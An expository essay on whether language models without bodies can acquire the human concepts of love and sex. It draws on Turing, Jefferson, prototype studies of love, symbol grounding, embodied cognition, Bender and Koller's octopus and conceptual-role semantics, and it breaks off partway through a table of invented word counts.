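# Whether an AI That Has Never Had a Body Can Learn What Love and Sex Are by Observation

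## What it would mean for a machine to have the concepts of love and sex

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. These collections include novels, divorce memoirs, sex-education leaflets and marriage law, and the resulting models answer questions about love and sex fluently. The models have no bodies, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether they can acquire the human concepts of love and sex from text alone. Some think that concepts require a body with senses and drives. Others think that language alone carries enough information, or that a speaker can borrow the meaning of words from the community that uses them. Still others hold that only people who have felt love or desire fully grasp what they are.

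### Turing, Jefferson and the disappointing tortoise

The question dates back at least to 1948, when the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a report not published until 1970. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Turing wrote that the "sure" way to build a thinking machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, with an immense computer controlling it all from a distance. Even then, the creature would have "no contact with food, sex, sport" and much else that interests people. Turing thought this approach too slow and impractical, and proposed instead to see what a brain could do more or less without a body. He suggested trying it on games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

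*Can machines think?*, Gonçalves's history of the disputes behind Turing's later work, quotes Turing's view that language learning would be the most impressive of the fields he was considering for a machine, but seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". This was wrong as a forecast about producing sentences, but it could still be right about having concepts, since a machine may be able to produce sentences about something without having the concept of it. Food, sex and sport are the first subjects in which to look for that gap.

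The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson went further in a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons of England the following June. Jefferson (1949), in *The mind of mechanical man*, said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, be warmed by flattery or "be charmed by sex". Part of his reasoning was physiological. Gonçalves draws attention to a passage in which Jefferson put the peculiarities of animal and human behaviour down to sex hormones, and to another about a mechanical tortoise. A good demonstrator might persuade the credulous that the toy was alive, but a real tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". (It's a good example, partly because the second judge is a would-be partner and not a spectator.)

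Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, quoted Jefferson's sentence and gave two answers. The first was that if one can be sure a machine thinks only by being that machine, the same is true of other people, and people ordinarily avoid this conclusion by a "polite convention that everyone thinks". The second was an oral examination in which an examiner asks a machine that has written a sonnet why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep giving such answers.

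Elsewhere in the paper, Turing listed "fall in love" among the things people say no machine will ever do. He replied that people usually offer no support for such claims and are generalising from the limited machines they have seen. Gonçalves takes this to mean that Turing thought a machine could fall in love. Turing's wording is more cautious, since he criticised the grounds for the denial but described no method by which a machine might fall in love. He also partly conceded another item on the list, that a machine could not enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought this inability matters because it makes it harder for a person and a machine to be friendly in the way that two people are.

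### Having the concept and having the feeling

Jefferson and Turing were partly addressing different things. Jefferson listed states, such as pleasure, grief and being charmed, while Turing's examination tests what a machine can do with words and ideas. A concept, as the term is used here, is whatever lets a thinker sort cases, draw inferences and think about a thing. Someone can have the concept of a state without having the state itself, and the reverse is also possible, as when a baby loves its mother with no idea of what love is.

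*Navigating intimate sexual partnerships in an era of HIV*, an interview study of couples in Eswatini, shows how complicated the relation between experiencing love and understanding it can be in adults. Women who felt that they had never experienced love in their relationships were clear about wanting it. One of them, in her twenties, explained that a man has many ways to show a woman that he loves her besides having sex with her. A married woman in her thirties said that she used to have love and could no longer explain it "because I don't have it". The younger woman's answer suggests that a person can understand love well without having experienced it, but the older woman's suggests that some of that understanding, or at least the ability to put it into words, may fade when the feeling goes.

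Even if Jefferson is right that no machine will ever be charmed by sex, it does not follow that no machine can have the concept of sex. He would also need the premise that nobody can have the concept of a state without having been in it, and most of the argument about machines is over some version of that premise. Similarly, a machine's perfect handling of the concept of love would not be evidence that it loved anyone.

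### Four tests

People who disagree about whether a machine "has the concept" are often applying different tests.

The least demanding test is whether the machine's words "love" and "sex" refer to love and sex. A child who has overheard the word "sex" and believes that it is kissing with the lights off is mistaken, but her belief is still about sex. One might ask whether "love" in a machine's sentence "she married him for love" refers to love or is only the string that tends to come next. One might also ask whether a machine and a nurse who give the same advice on contraception are talking about the same act. Good answers alone cannot settle this, since a sceptic can always reply that the answers are about sex only because readers take them that way.

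Example cases can test whether a machine sorts and infers correctly. A tester could ask it whether a man who reads his wife's messages every night is right to tell her that he does it out of love, or whether two people who kissed and slept in the same bed had sex, and whether one of them could be pregnant from it. Human agreement has to serve as the answer key for the question about the husband, because it has no answer that everyone can check, as the pregnancy question does. *Do People Agree on What Makes One Feel Loved?* (Oravecz, Muth and Vandekerckhove, 2016) built a similar key by asking lay participants whether various everyday scenarios were signs of being loved. It derived the consensus from their replies and measured how far each participant agreed with it. Since individuals differ in how closely they follow the consensus, demanding perfect agreement from a machine would be unfair.

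Having a concept also involves knowing which of its features matter most and which other concepts it resembles. For love, this includes judging whether a couple's love would suffer more if they stopped being honest with each other or if they stopped getting butterflies in the stomach. For sex, it includes judging whether sex is more like eating, dancing or making a promise. A machine could sort every clear case correctly and still misjudge which features matter most, for instance by treating love as chiefly a legal status.

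The last test is whether the machine knows what love and sex are like, such as how it feels to be aroused or to wait for a reply from someone you have just fallen for. A good description of these feelings is poor evidence that the machine knows them, because it can draw on thousands of such descriptions in fiction. Philosophers also dispute whether any concept in this area can be learned only through experience. Turing's imitation game could not test for this knowledge, since he designed it so that the interrogator could not see or touch the contestants, who could boast about their charms without having to demonstrate them.

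### What people put into the concept of love

Testing whether a machine has the concept of love would be quick if love had a strict definition. Fehr and Russell (1991) ran six studies on whether it has one, in *The Concept of Love Viewed From a Prototype Perspective*. On the classical view, as they describe it, having a concept means knowing, at least implicitly, a set of features that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership of the category. On the rival prototype view, which goes back to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people's knowledge centres on a list of typical features, none of them strictly required, and the boundaries with neighbouring concepts are blurred.

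The most detailed evidence about the concept of love comes from Fehr's 1986 University of British Columbia thesis, *Prototype analysis of the concepts of love and commitment*. One group of people listed features of love, and another rated how central each feature was. The raters agreed with one another, and the features listed most often also got higher ratings. Fehr then tested whether centrality had effects when people weren't asked about it directly. People falsely remembered seeing central features that had not been on a list, but did not falsely remember peripheral ones. A hedge such as "sort of" sounded odd before a central feature and natural before a peripheral one. Readers also thought a loving couple's love had declined more when the couple violated a central feature than when they violated a peripheral one. Fehr concluded that people can use the concept of love in a predictable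 and orderly way without being able to define it. A machine should therefore not fail for lacking a definition. Several of these experiments use only words, so researchers could run them on a language model almost unchanged.

As for the features themselves, a textbook table, Macmillan's *Components of Love*, sorts them under passion, intimacy and commitment, the three components in the theory of the psychologist Robert Sternberg. Sternberg (1986) treated intimacy as largely a matter of emotional involvement, commitment as a matter of thought and decision, and passion as arousal. For the question of what a machine could learn by watching or reading, a different division is more useful:

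- Bodily features include a faster heartbeat, butterflies in the stomach and sexual passion.
- Euphoria is emotional. So are joy and elation, and on the darker side anxiety and jealousy, all of which *The Structure of the Concepts Related to Love Spectrum* counts among the feelings that belong to love.
- Social features are things that people do with and for each other: talking freely about anything, giving support, being patient.
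- Loyalty, honesty and putting the other person first are normative, in that a lover who lacks them has let someone down.

Many of the features on the list are social or normative, and these appear in what people say and do, which can be recorded in writing. The written record also includes the bodily features, but as people's reports of them.

How much the bodily features matter depends on the kind of love. Fehr (1994), in *Prototype-Based Assessment of Laypeoples Views of Love*, observed that researchers had concentrated on romantic and passionate love, although love of friends and family may be more salient to ordinary people. In the ratings that accompany the brain-imaging study *Six types of loves differentially recruit reward and social cognition brain areas*, romantic and parental love scored highest on all seven scales, while love for strangers corresponded least to the participants'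 own idea of love. Bodily features matter more in romantic love. Regan, Kocan and Whitlock (1998), in *Ain't love grand!*, asked people to list the features of romantic love, and the most common answers were trust, sexual attraction or desire, and acceptance. In a second study, raters placed sexual attraction among the central features, along with trust and honesty. A machine that understood desire poorly would therefore understand romantic love poorly, but it might still understand a mother's love for her son well.

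Bergner, Davis and colleagues (2013) challenge the prototype account in *Characteristics of romantic love*. They argue from four studies with 390 participants that romantic love may not be a prototype concept, and they call their own account essentialist. If they are right, matching people's typicality ratings would be weaker evidence that a machine has the concept than it seems, and sorting cases correctly would be stronger evidence. It is safest to use both tests.

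### What people put into the concept of sex

The word "sex" can refer to several concepts, including an act, a drive, a biological category and a social practice, and different kinds of features are most important in each.

| Sense of "sex" | Bodily | Emotional | Social | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | touch, arousal, orgasm | pleasure, closeness, embarrassment | a partner, an invitation | consent, fidelity |
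| Drive | hormones, arousal | desire, frustration | attraction to a particular person | restraint |
| Biological category | anatomy, chromosomes, egg and sperm | | | |
| Social practice | | pride, shame | courtship, marriage, prostitution | law, taboo, religious rules |

Both sides in the old dispute moved between these senses of "sex". When Jefferson spoke of being charmed by sex, he meant the drive. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator first has to tell a man from a woman. Turing writes that the interrogator "may be of either sex", meaning the biological category. Gonçalves argues that Turing brought gender into the game as a reply to Jefferson's remarks about hormones.

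The biological category raises no special difficulty for a machine without a body. Students learn about chromosomes and gametes from textbooks, as they learn about isotopes, without having to feel them. The social practice also consists largely of rules and customs that people write down. The act and the drive are harder, because much of what people mean by them is touch, arousal and wanting. From here on, "sex" means the act and the drive, along with the social practice where it governs them.

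### How a language model learns

Training begins with the text itself. Engineers cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give the model a passage with the continuation hidden. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm compares this forecast with the token that really followed and computes an error:

error = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

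Suppose the training text contains the sentence "After forty years he still brought her flowers", and the model has to predict the last word. If it gives "flowers" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms); at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. For large models, it repeats this step over trillions of tokens, adjusting billions of weights, and nobody programs in a definition of love.

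In training, the weights come to encode a system of vectors. Each token enters the network as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Successive layers recompute the list using the surrounding words, so "heart" ends up in one region after "the surgeon opened his" and in another after "she broke his". Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, because similar vectors help to predict similar continuations. Linguists call the pattern of which words occur together distributional structure, and a model that has seen only text has nothing else to learn from.

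Multimodal models, which also learn from images, sound or video, process pictures in much the same way as text. In a common design, another network cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector that the language model can process alongside words. By training on pictures with their captions, the model learns to predict "the couple are kissing" from the patches. For this purpose, a video is a series of images, often with sound. All these inputs are recorded patterns of light or sound and contain no warmth, pressure or smell.

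Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant. People write sample answers, and the model learns to predict them. Raters also compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. In 1950 Turing described a simple machine that learned in a similar way, with reward and punishment signals that altered the chance that it would repeat what it had just done. He noted that his definitions of reward and punishment "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". He also noted that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information he can convey is limited to the number of rewards and punishments he gives. Raters face the same limit, since a choice between two answers carries at most one bit, far less than a page of prose. So most of what a model has learned about love probably comes from prediction,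 while post-training does a lot to shape how the assistant talks about love and about itself. A developer can train an assistant to deny having feelings or to profess them, so neither statement is much evidence about what love is like.

### Three grades of observation

Observation here means learning from a record of what others say and do, without acting on them or getting a response. Text alone is the most limited kind of record. From it, a model can learn how a marriage ended by reading the letters, the lawyers' bills and the novel that one of the spouses wrote afterwards. Images and video add much that people seldom write down, such as how close two people stand or how long one hesitates before taking the other's hand.

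Conversation with feedback is a third grade, and it borders on participation, which is learning by acting on others and getting a response. A user can tell an assistant that its advice about her boyfriend was useless. But the model's weights usually stay fixed during the conversation, so her complaint affects only the rest of that conversation unless the developer later uses the exchange or her rating for training. This participation is limited and takes place entirely in words or pictures, and none of the three grades provides direct experience of being touched or of wanting someone.

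Video captures much more of a scene than text does, but Turing might not have ranked the grades on that basis. In his 1948 report, as Brooks recounts it, he held that people learn mostly from the culture of the people around them. In 1950 he wrote that a machine's teachers need not worry too much about legs and eyes. He used Helen Keller as an example to argue that education requires teacher and pupil to communicate in both directions. On that view, lacking a body would hold a machine back less than never getting a response from anyone.

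## The view that concepts need a body

Many psychologists and linguists think Turing was wrong to give legs and eyes so little importance, at least if a machine is to know what its words refer to. They argue that a learner can get only so far by explaining words with other words, and that she also needs senses and actions of her own, and perhaps feelings. If they are right, love and sex should be among the hardest concepts for a machine trained on text to learn.

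### The Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every character they look up leads only to more characters. Harnad thought this would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, and he believed that a computer program that only manipulates symbols is in that position.

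Harnad asked how a system's words could have meaning for the system itself, and he called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is whatever connects a word to the thing it is about. The words in a book have meaning because readers supply it.

His answer starts with the senses. A child who sees many horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on her retina, and with feedback she learns to detect the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. She then connects the name "horse" to this ability. If she has learned "stripes" in the same way, someone can tell her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and she should recognise the first zebra she sees. Her word "zebra" is grounded through the other two. Some words for feelings could work similarly. A girl who knows fear and what it is to be someone's favourite could learn "jealousy" as the fear of losing that place to somebody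 else.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising symbolic AI, meaning programs that handle symbols by explicit rules, and that he hoped to solve the problem by combining such programs with neural networks. His worry still applies to language models trained only on text, even though they are neural networks, because they receive only the names of things. The network in his proposal receives sights and sounds and learns to name them.

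### How many words need grounding

On Harnad's account, people can learn most words from definitions if they have a base of words to start from. The 2008 paper *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* asked how large that base has to be. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues worked out an answer for four English dictionaries. They treated each dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from every word in a definition to the word it helps define, and ignored grammatical words such as "not" and "if".

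Suppose that a reader already knows the words in some set U. She can learn a new word from U if every word in its definition is either in U or is one that she can learn from U by further looking up. U is a grounding set if this eventually gives her the whole dictionary, V:

Def(U) ∪ U = V

Def(U) stands for all the words that she can learn from U. A minimal grounding set is a grounding set of the smallest possible size. This invented dictionary of eight words shows how it works:

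| Word | Definition | Words the reader must know |
|---|---|---|
| love | affection with desire | affection, desire |
| lover | one who loves | love |
| affection | a warm feeling | warm, feeling |
| desire | a feeling of wanting | feeling, want |
| want | to feel desire | feeling, desire |
| feeling | anything like being warm, being cold or wanting | warm, cold, want |
| warm | not cold | cold |
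| cold | not warm | warm |

A reader who knows none of the eight words goes round in circles. "Warm" leads to "cold" and back, and "want" leads to "desire" and back. To escape, she needs to know at least one word in every circle. Every circle except the one between "warm" and "cold" includes "want", so "want" and "warm" are enough. From "warm" she gets "cold", and from these and "want" she gets "feeling". "Desire" and "affection" follow, then "love", then "lover". "Want" and "cold" would also be enough, but no single word would be. For example, knowing only "love" would help her only with "lover".

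(The base in this example consists of a bodily sensation and a drive because the definitions lead there. If the dictionary had defined "affection" as "mild love", the reader would have faced another circle, and "love" could have been part of a grounding set.)

In four real dictionaries, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found minimal sets that were between 1 and 2 per cent of the vocabulary. The sets had 373 words for a dictionary of 25,132 words, 452 for one of 31,026, 1,094 for one of 85,195 and 1,396 for one of 91,388. The last two sets may be slightly larger than the true minimum, which becomes very hard to compute as dictionaries grow.

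If people learn the base through their senses, its words should be more concrete than other words. The evidence is mixed. Picard, Lord and colleagues (2013) reported in *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* that words in minimal sets are more concrete than the rest of the dictionary, and that people learn them earlier. In the later analysis, the words at the very centre of the dictionary were also learned early but were about as abstract as those at the edge.

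Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think that almost certainly no one learns one minimal set of words by experience and all the rest by definition. Their method uses only the first meaning of each word and ignores word order, so it would treat "she wants to be loved" and "she loves to be wanted" as the same definition. The method also depends on definitions conveying concepts, but Fehr and Russell found little sign that people's concept of love has a strict definition. For example, "affection with desire" does not describe the love between a mother and her son.

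Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that someone can learn "Schadenfreude" from its definition, "glee at another's misfortune", but has to learn "glee" from examples. A teacher points to people who look and act gleeful and have reason to be, and then to people who don't. This looks like learning by observation, but they explain in a footnote that people can agree on words for private feelings because they have similar experiences as well as similar outward behaviour. A father who points to the grandparents holding hands and says that they love each other is talking to a child who is already fond of someone. It is hard to say whether a pupil who had never been fond of anyone would learn the same thing from the pointing.

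### What could ground the word "love"

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that people think about things partly by re-enacting what it was like to perceive them. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, describe his theory, perceptual symbol systems, as one of the two most often cited in research on how concepts depend on the senses and the body. According to the theory, when a person handles a cup, their brain keeps fragments of its colour, shape and feel. When they later hear about a cup on a table, their brain recombines the relevant fragments into a simulation, which they use to think about it. Brain scans give this some support, since reading or hearing the word "kick", for example, activates areas that are also involved in kicking.

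Barsalou's theory covers abstract concepts like love by including interoception, the sensing of one's own bodily states, such as heartbeat and warmth. On this theory, thinking about a first kiss partly re-enacts the touch, the smell of the other person's hair and the nervous stomach beforehand. A language model has no recorded experiences of this kind to re-enact.

Other psychologists propose that emotion connects abstract words to experience, as physical objects do for concrete words. In *The representation of abstract words* (2011), Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues examined the two leading explanations of why people handle the two kinds of words differently and found that neither fitted the experimental results. Part of the evidence comes from tasks in which people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. Once the researchers allowed for how easily people could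 picture a word or think of a context for it, people recognized abstract words faster than concrete ones, which the researchers attributed to the abstract words' emotional content. "Love" is an obvious candidate for a word grounded in emotion, so if they are right, a machine without emotions lacks that grounding for it.

The proposal is reasonable, but recognising "love" quickly as an English word requires much less than understanding love. People might recognise emotional words quickly because those words catch their attention. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the finding, say it is still unclear how this task relates to differences in meaning.

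The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson drew their evidence from everyday metaphors. English speakers talk of a warm welcome, a cold husband, close friends, and couples who have drifted apart. They describe sexual desire as burning or as a hunger. Lakoff and Johnson held that such phrases reflect how people think. In their account, a baby feels warmth and affection together when her mother holds her, and the association lasts long after she learns to tell them apart. Later she uses what she knows of temperature and distance to reason about relationships.

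These metaphors, however, appear throughout written language. A model can learn from novels that a cold husband is unaffectionate, that he may thaw, and that a couple who have drifted apart may still share a bed. The more bodily experience has shaped language, the more a reader without a body can learn about that influence from text. The existence of these metaphors therefore does not show that a body is indispensable. Showing that would require metaphors of love that such a reader gets wrong because it has never been warm or been held.

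### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning at all. They call any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, form. Meaning, in their sense, is a relation M between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. Understanding an expression e means working out the intent i behind it. "I love you" can be a declaration, an apology or a way to end a phone call, and a listener uses the sentence's ordinary meaning and her knowledge of the situation to tell which. A language model is trained only on members of E.

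In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. He still could not pick out a coconut from several objects placed in front of him.

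Eventually O feels lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself. Small talk goes well, because it is mainly social and only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a catapult that throws coconuts and asks how B's version turned out. O cannot build one, since he doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do after similar messages. A may well accept the answer, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller conclude that anyone who has learned language from form alone will sooner or later use it differently from someone who knows what the words refer to.

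If A and B had been lovers, O might have gone undetected for much longer. "I miss you too" is nearly always a good answer to "I miss you", and giving it requires no knowledge of physical objects such as coconuts. So a machine's fluent endearments are weak evidence that it understands love because, as Bender and Koller argue, the person who receives them may be supplying the meaning.

Bender and Koller's forecast about behaviour has not held up well. They put a version of the bear question to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give usable advice. One reason is that the octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas language models train on survival manuals by people who have met bears. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, adds that Bender and Koller expected a model that learns from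 form alone to be unable to do arithmetic, and that other researchers have since trained small language models to add. He compares the octopus to the astronomers who used observations of the sky to work out how the planets move. He grants that the octopus, unlike the astronomers, cannot influence which observations he gets, and that this may affect how fast he learns. But if the octopus prefers the simplest theory that accounts for all the messages, Guerzhoy sees no clear reason why he could not arrive at a roughly correct one.

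The claim about meaning itself is harder to test. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the proof straightforward and convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not others. The proof works if meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. Someone who thinks the meaning of "love" consists largely in its connections with "trust", "desire" and "marriage" will not accept that definition.

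Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish that a learner needs a body. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) considers what would happen if the cable also carried images, sound and sensor readings from the islands. O could then learn which words go with which sights without ever touching an islander, and his remaining difficulty might be the practical one of getting enough data. On the report's interpretation, Bender and Koller allow that this could make a difference, especially if O could also cooperate with the islanders.

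### Bodies with purposes

Some defenders of the view insist on a human body. The psychologist Arthur Glenberg and the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones, in an article for The Conversation, wrote that a language model will not understand language as humans do without "a humanlike body, senses, purposes and ways of life". People understand a paper sandwich wrapper partly by knowing that they can use their hands to fold it, screw it up and throw it, or cover their hair with it if they work in a kitchen. The psychologist J. J. Gibson called such possibilities for action affordances.

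Jones was part of a team that tested GPT-3, a later OpenAI model, on Glenberg's questions about affordances, written some twenty years earlier. GPT-3 chose a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos flask for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun over a sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair. Overall, it did better than the older computer model that Glenberg had tested but significantly worse than people.

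Its successor, GPT-4, answered all three questions correctly. Glenberg and Jones suggest that the examples may have been in its training data, or that its size or training on images may have helped. They also found a new error. GPT-4 answered that a cup with the bottom cut off would hold water better than a lightbulb with the bottom cut off. Still, answering the original questions clearly did not require a body. Defenders of the view that concepts need a body can always look for a stranger object, but if each new model correctly answers the questions that the previous one got wrong, the failures are better evidence about particular models than about what a body is needed for.

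The argument from purposes is stronger, at least for love. Kennington (2023), in *On the Computational Modeling of Meaning*, draws on research into how children learn to speak. Children want contact with other people, including affection and intimacy with their caregivers, and he doubts that they would learn language without the motive to interact. They also understand why someone reaches for a toy because they have reached for things themselves. On this view, a child wants love before she has a word for it, and she learns words partly because she wants it. A language model in training has no comparable motive.

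This difference is real, but it concerns how children acquire the concept, and two people can acquire the same concept in different ways. One might learn what a divorce is from her parents' divorce, and another from a law course. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) gives a harder example, the word "red". Kennington's students all know what it means, but none can explain it, because they learned it from red things. "Desire" may be more like "red" than like "divorce".

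### The argument and its weakest premise

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Words cannot all get their meaning from other words, so some must connect to the world in another way.
2. That connection must run through the learner's own senses, actions and feelings.
3. The concepts of love and sex depend on words with such a connection, including "warm", "touch" and "want".
4. A language model has no senses, actions or feelings of its own.
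5. Therefore a language model does not have the concepts of love and sex.

The regress in premise 1 is a serious problem for anyone who has only a dictionary. But language models learn from how words are used in billions of sentences, which may constrain what the words could be about far more tightly than definitions do. Premise 4 is fair for a model trained only on text, apart from the open question of whether it has feelings. It's less accurate for multimodal models, which receive images and sound but not touch or warmth.

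The third premise supports the claim that a learner needs some body and some experience, but it does not show that the learner must have been in love. Many features of love, such as loyalty and honesty, are social or normative. On Harnad's account, even "loyal" would eventually trace back to words that someone learned through the senses, but these could be words such as "stay" and "leave".

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and on the requirement that the connection be the learner's own. Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, defends that requirement in a dialogue with GPT-4, arguing that grounding always works from the bottom up. A definition helps a learner only if its words are already grounded in her own head, so a model without direct grounding cannot gain any from definitions. Harnad compares such a model to a dictionary, whose words depend on the lexicographers' experience.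 He grants, though, that it can pass on meanings to people who do have grounding. A widow of eighty can learn what a "situationship" is by asking an assistant, because she knows what it is to see a man regularly and not know where she stands. On Harnad's view, the assistant still lacks the concept she has learned from it. He also admits to being surprised by how much models can do without grounding.

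It isn't obvious what the widow has that matters here. In 1990 Harnad proposed a behavioural test of whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its words refer to. A machine with a camera that reliably told couples in love from colleagues would go some way towards passing, even without a heartbeat. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues ask for more, since they define categorising as doing the right thing with the right kind of thing, and they include mating among the things to do. But Harnad does not require feeling. In 2025 he says that nobody knows why a robot with the full human range of speech and action would need to feel anything. His argument therefore requires senses and actions, the proposal about emotion requires feelings, and Glenberg and Jones require human purposes and ways of life, so evidence for one of these requirements is not automatically evidence for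 the others.

The experiments on people do not settle the matter either. Friedrich and colleagues, who work in this field, think that considerable evidence supports its central idea but that its theories became too detailed too early. They say that researchers use the same terms for different claims and test the theories unsystematically, and that the central claims are hard to prove false. They also say that listing the bodily systems that might ground a concept does little more than correlate a brain state with behaviour. They do not present these criticisms as a refutation, and they agree with Harnad that the words of language models lack grounding. They report that the most widely accepted view is now a hybrid, in which people represent concepts partly through bodily experience and partly in forms closer to language. If that's right, a machine without a body might share some of the human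 concept of love and miss the rest.

Brain scans can show only how people, who all have bodies, understand "love". They cannot establish Premise 2, which is about what any learner must do. The premise is most plausible for sensations. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues argue that people can learn nearly all words from definitions, but they say a person must experience a new sensation first-hand to understand the word for it. Sexual arousal is a good candidate for that exception. Loyalty and patience are not sensations, so the case for needing a body to understand them is much weaker.

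## The view that language is enough

A rival view holds that a learner does not have to connect words to the world for herself. Its defenders argue that the concept of love is defined mostly by its relations to other concepts, such as trust, desire and marriage, and that a learner can find those relations in people's writing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

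### Concepts as roles

A concept's conceptual role is the part it plays in inference and in relation to other concepts. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) illustrates the idea with the physics equation f = ma, which states how force, mass and acceleration are related without defining any of them. Most people who use the equation can say very little about what forces or masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about force still mean something.

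Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller, whose octopus could not pick out a coconut, assume that meaning depends on reference without showing it. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful although nobody can point to what they refer to, and a treaty or a marriage remains valid if the paper it is written on burns. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends on how stamps are used. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass or larger than a house, and people would still call them stamps because they pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered.

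Love fits this account fairly well. Nursing a husband through an illness and phoning him every night from another continent have almost no physical features in common, but people recognise both as love because both imply that the wife cares about him. Sex fits less well, because at least one physical feature, touch, matters a great deal to the concept. People argue about whether phone sex is sex because touch is missing. But a reader could learn that touch matters from the argument, without having touched anyone.

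Piantadosi and Hill claim only that language models have some important aspects of human concepts and lack others, and they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. People had a concept of water before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched that concept. Pictures or a body would likewise enrich a text-trained model's concept of love, which would be thinner without them but not empty. Piantadosi and Hill also concede that models lack knowledge of the goals and desires that drive how people use words. This gap is much larger for "desire" than for "invoice".

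The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick is more cautious. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), she asks whether language models could serve as models of how adults understand language. Critics say they could not, because text-only models lack grounding. Pavlick accepts that these models lack grounding but denies that this rules them out, since philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how far meaning depends on it. A lack of communicative intent does not by itself rule out meaning either, because someone who invents a notation to work out a problem means something by the symbols even if she never intends to show them to anyone. Whether meaning requires contact with the world is a separate question, and Pavlick's examples of words that might require it include "furious" and "hungry". She concludes that researchers have to examine what models represent internally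 and compare it with what people represent. She says that she is arguing for a minority opinion and that the debate is still "anybody's game".

### Why prediction rewards tracking feelings

Even if concepts are roles, a model trained on text has to find those roles in the text. Piantadosi and Hill think it can, because people's concepts helped to produce the text. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them. Piantadosi and Hill also draw an analogy with mathematics, where a record of a single changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions. This is a reason to distrust intuitions about what a learner can't work out, though it doesn't prove that anyone can reconstruct thought from text.

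People's feelings affect what they say, so a model that keeps track of those feelings should predict their words better. In chapter two of a novel, for example, Anna finds a hotel receipt in her husband's coat. In chapter three he tells her that he had to work late, and the text continues: "Poor you," she said coldly. A model that used only the nearby words would predict something like "kindly". To predict "coldly", a model has to take into account that Anna saw the receipt in chapter two, that her husband doesn't know this, and that a jealous person may hide her suspicion badly. If this raises the probability of "coldly" from 0.01 to 0.2, the training error on that word falls from 4.6 to 1.6.

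A text can show grief without using any emotional words. A widower lays the table for two, stops, and puts one plate back in the cupboard. He puts it back because his wife has died, and a model that has lost track of her death will assign the sentence a low probability.

Training repeats this over an enormous number of stories, letters and forum posts. Memorising Anna's line helps predict one sentence, but learning that jealous people tend to suspect, check and pretend not to mind helps predict thousands, which is a reason to expect a model to learn more than phrases. But training rewards anything that reduces the error, and clichés may predict a bad novel nearly as well as an understanding of jealousy would. Training also rewards predicting how authors portray jealous people, even where the portrayal is wrong.

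### What a table of counts recovers

The small table below uses invented numbers to show how relations between concepts can appear in word counts. Each row covers 100 occasions when the word on the left appeared near one of six context words.

| | kiss | trust | bed | jealous | wedding | pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 32 | 30 | 9 | 16 | 10 | 3 | 100 |
| sex | 30 | 11 | 36 | 14 | 3 | 6 | 100 |
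| friendship | 5 | 54 | 2 | 20 | 9 | 10 | 100 |
| marriage | 12 | 22 | 12 | 9 | 36 | 9 | 100 |
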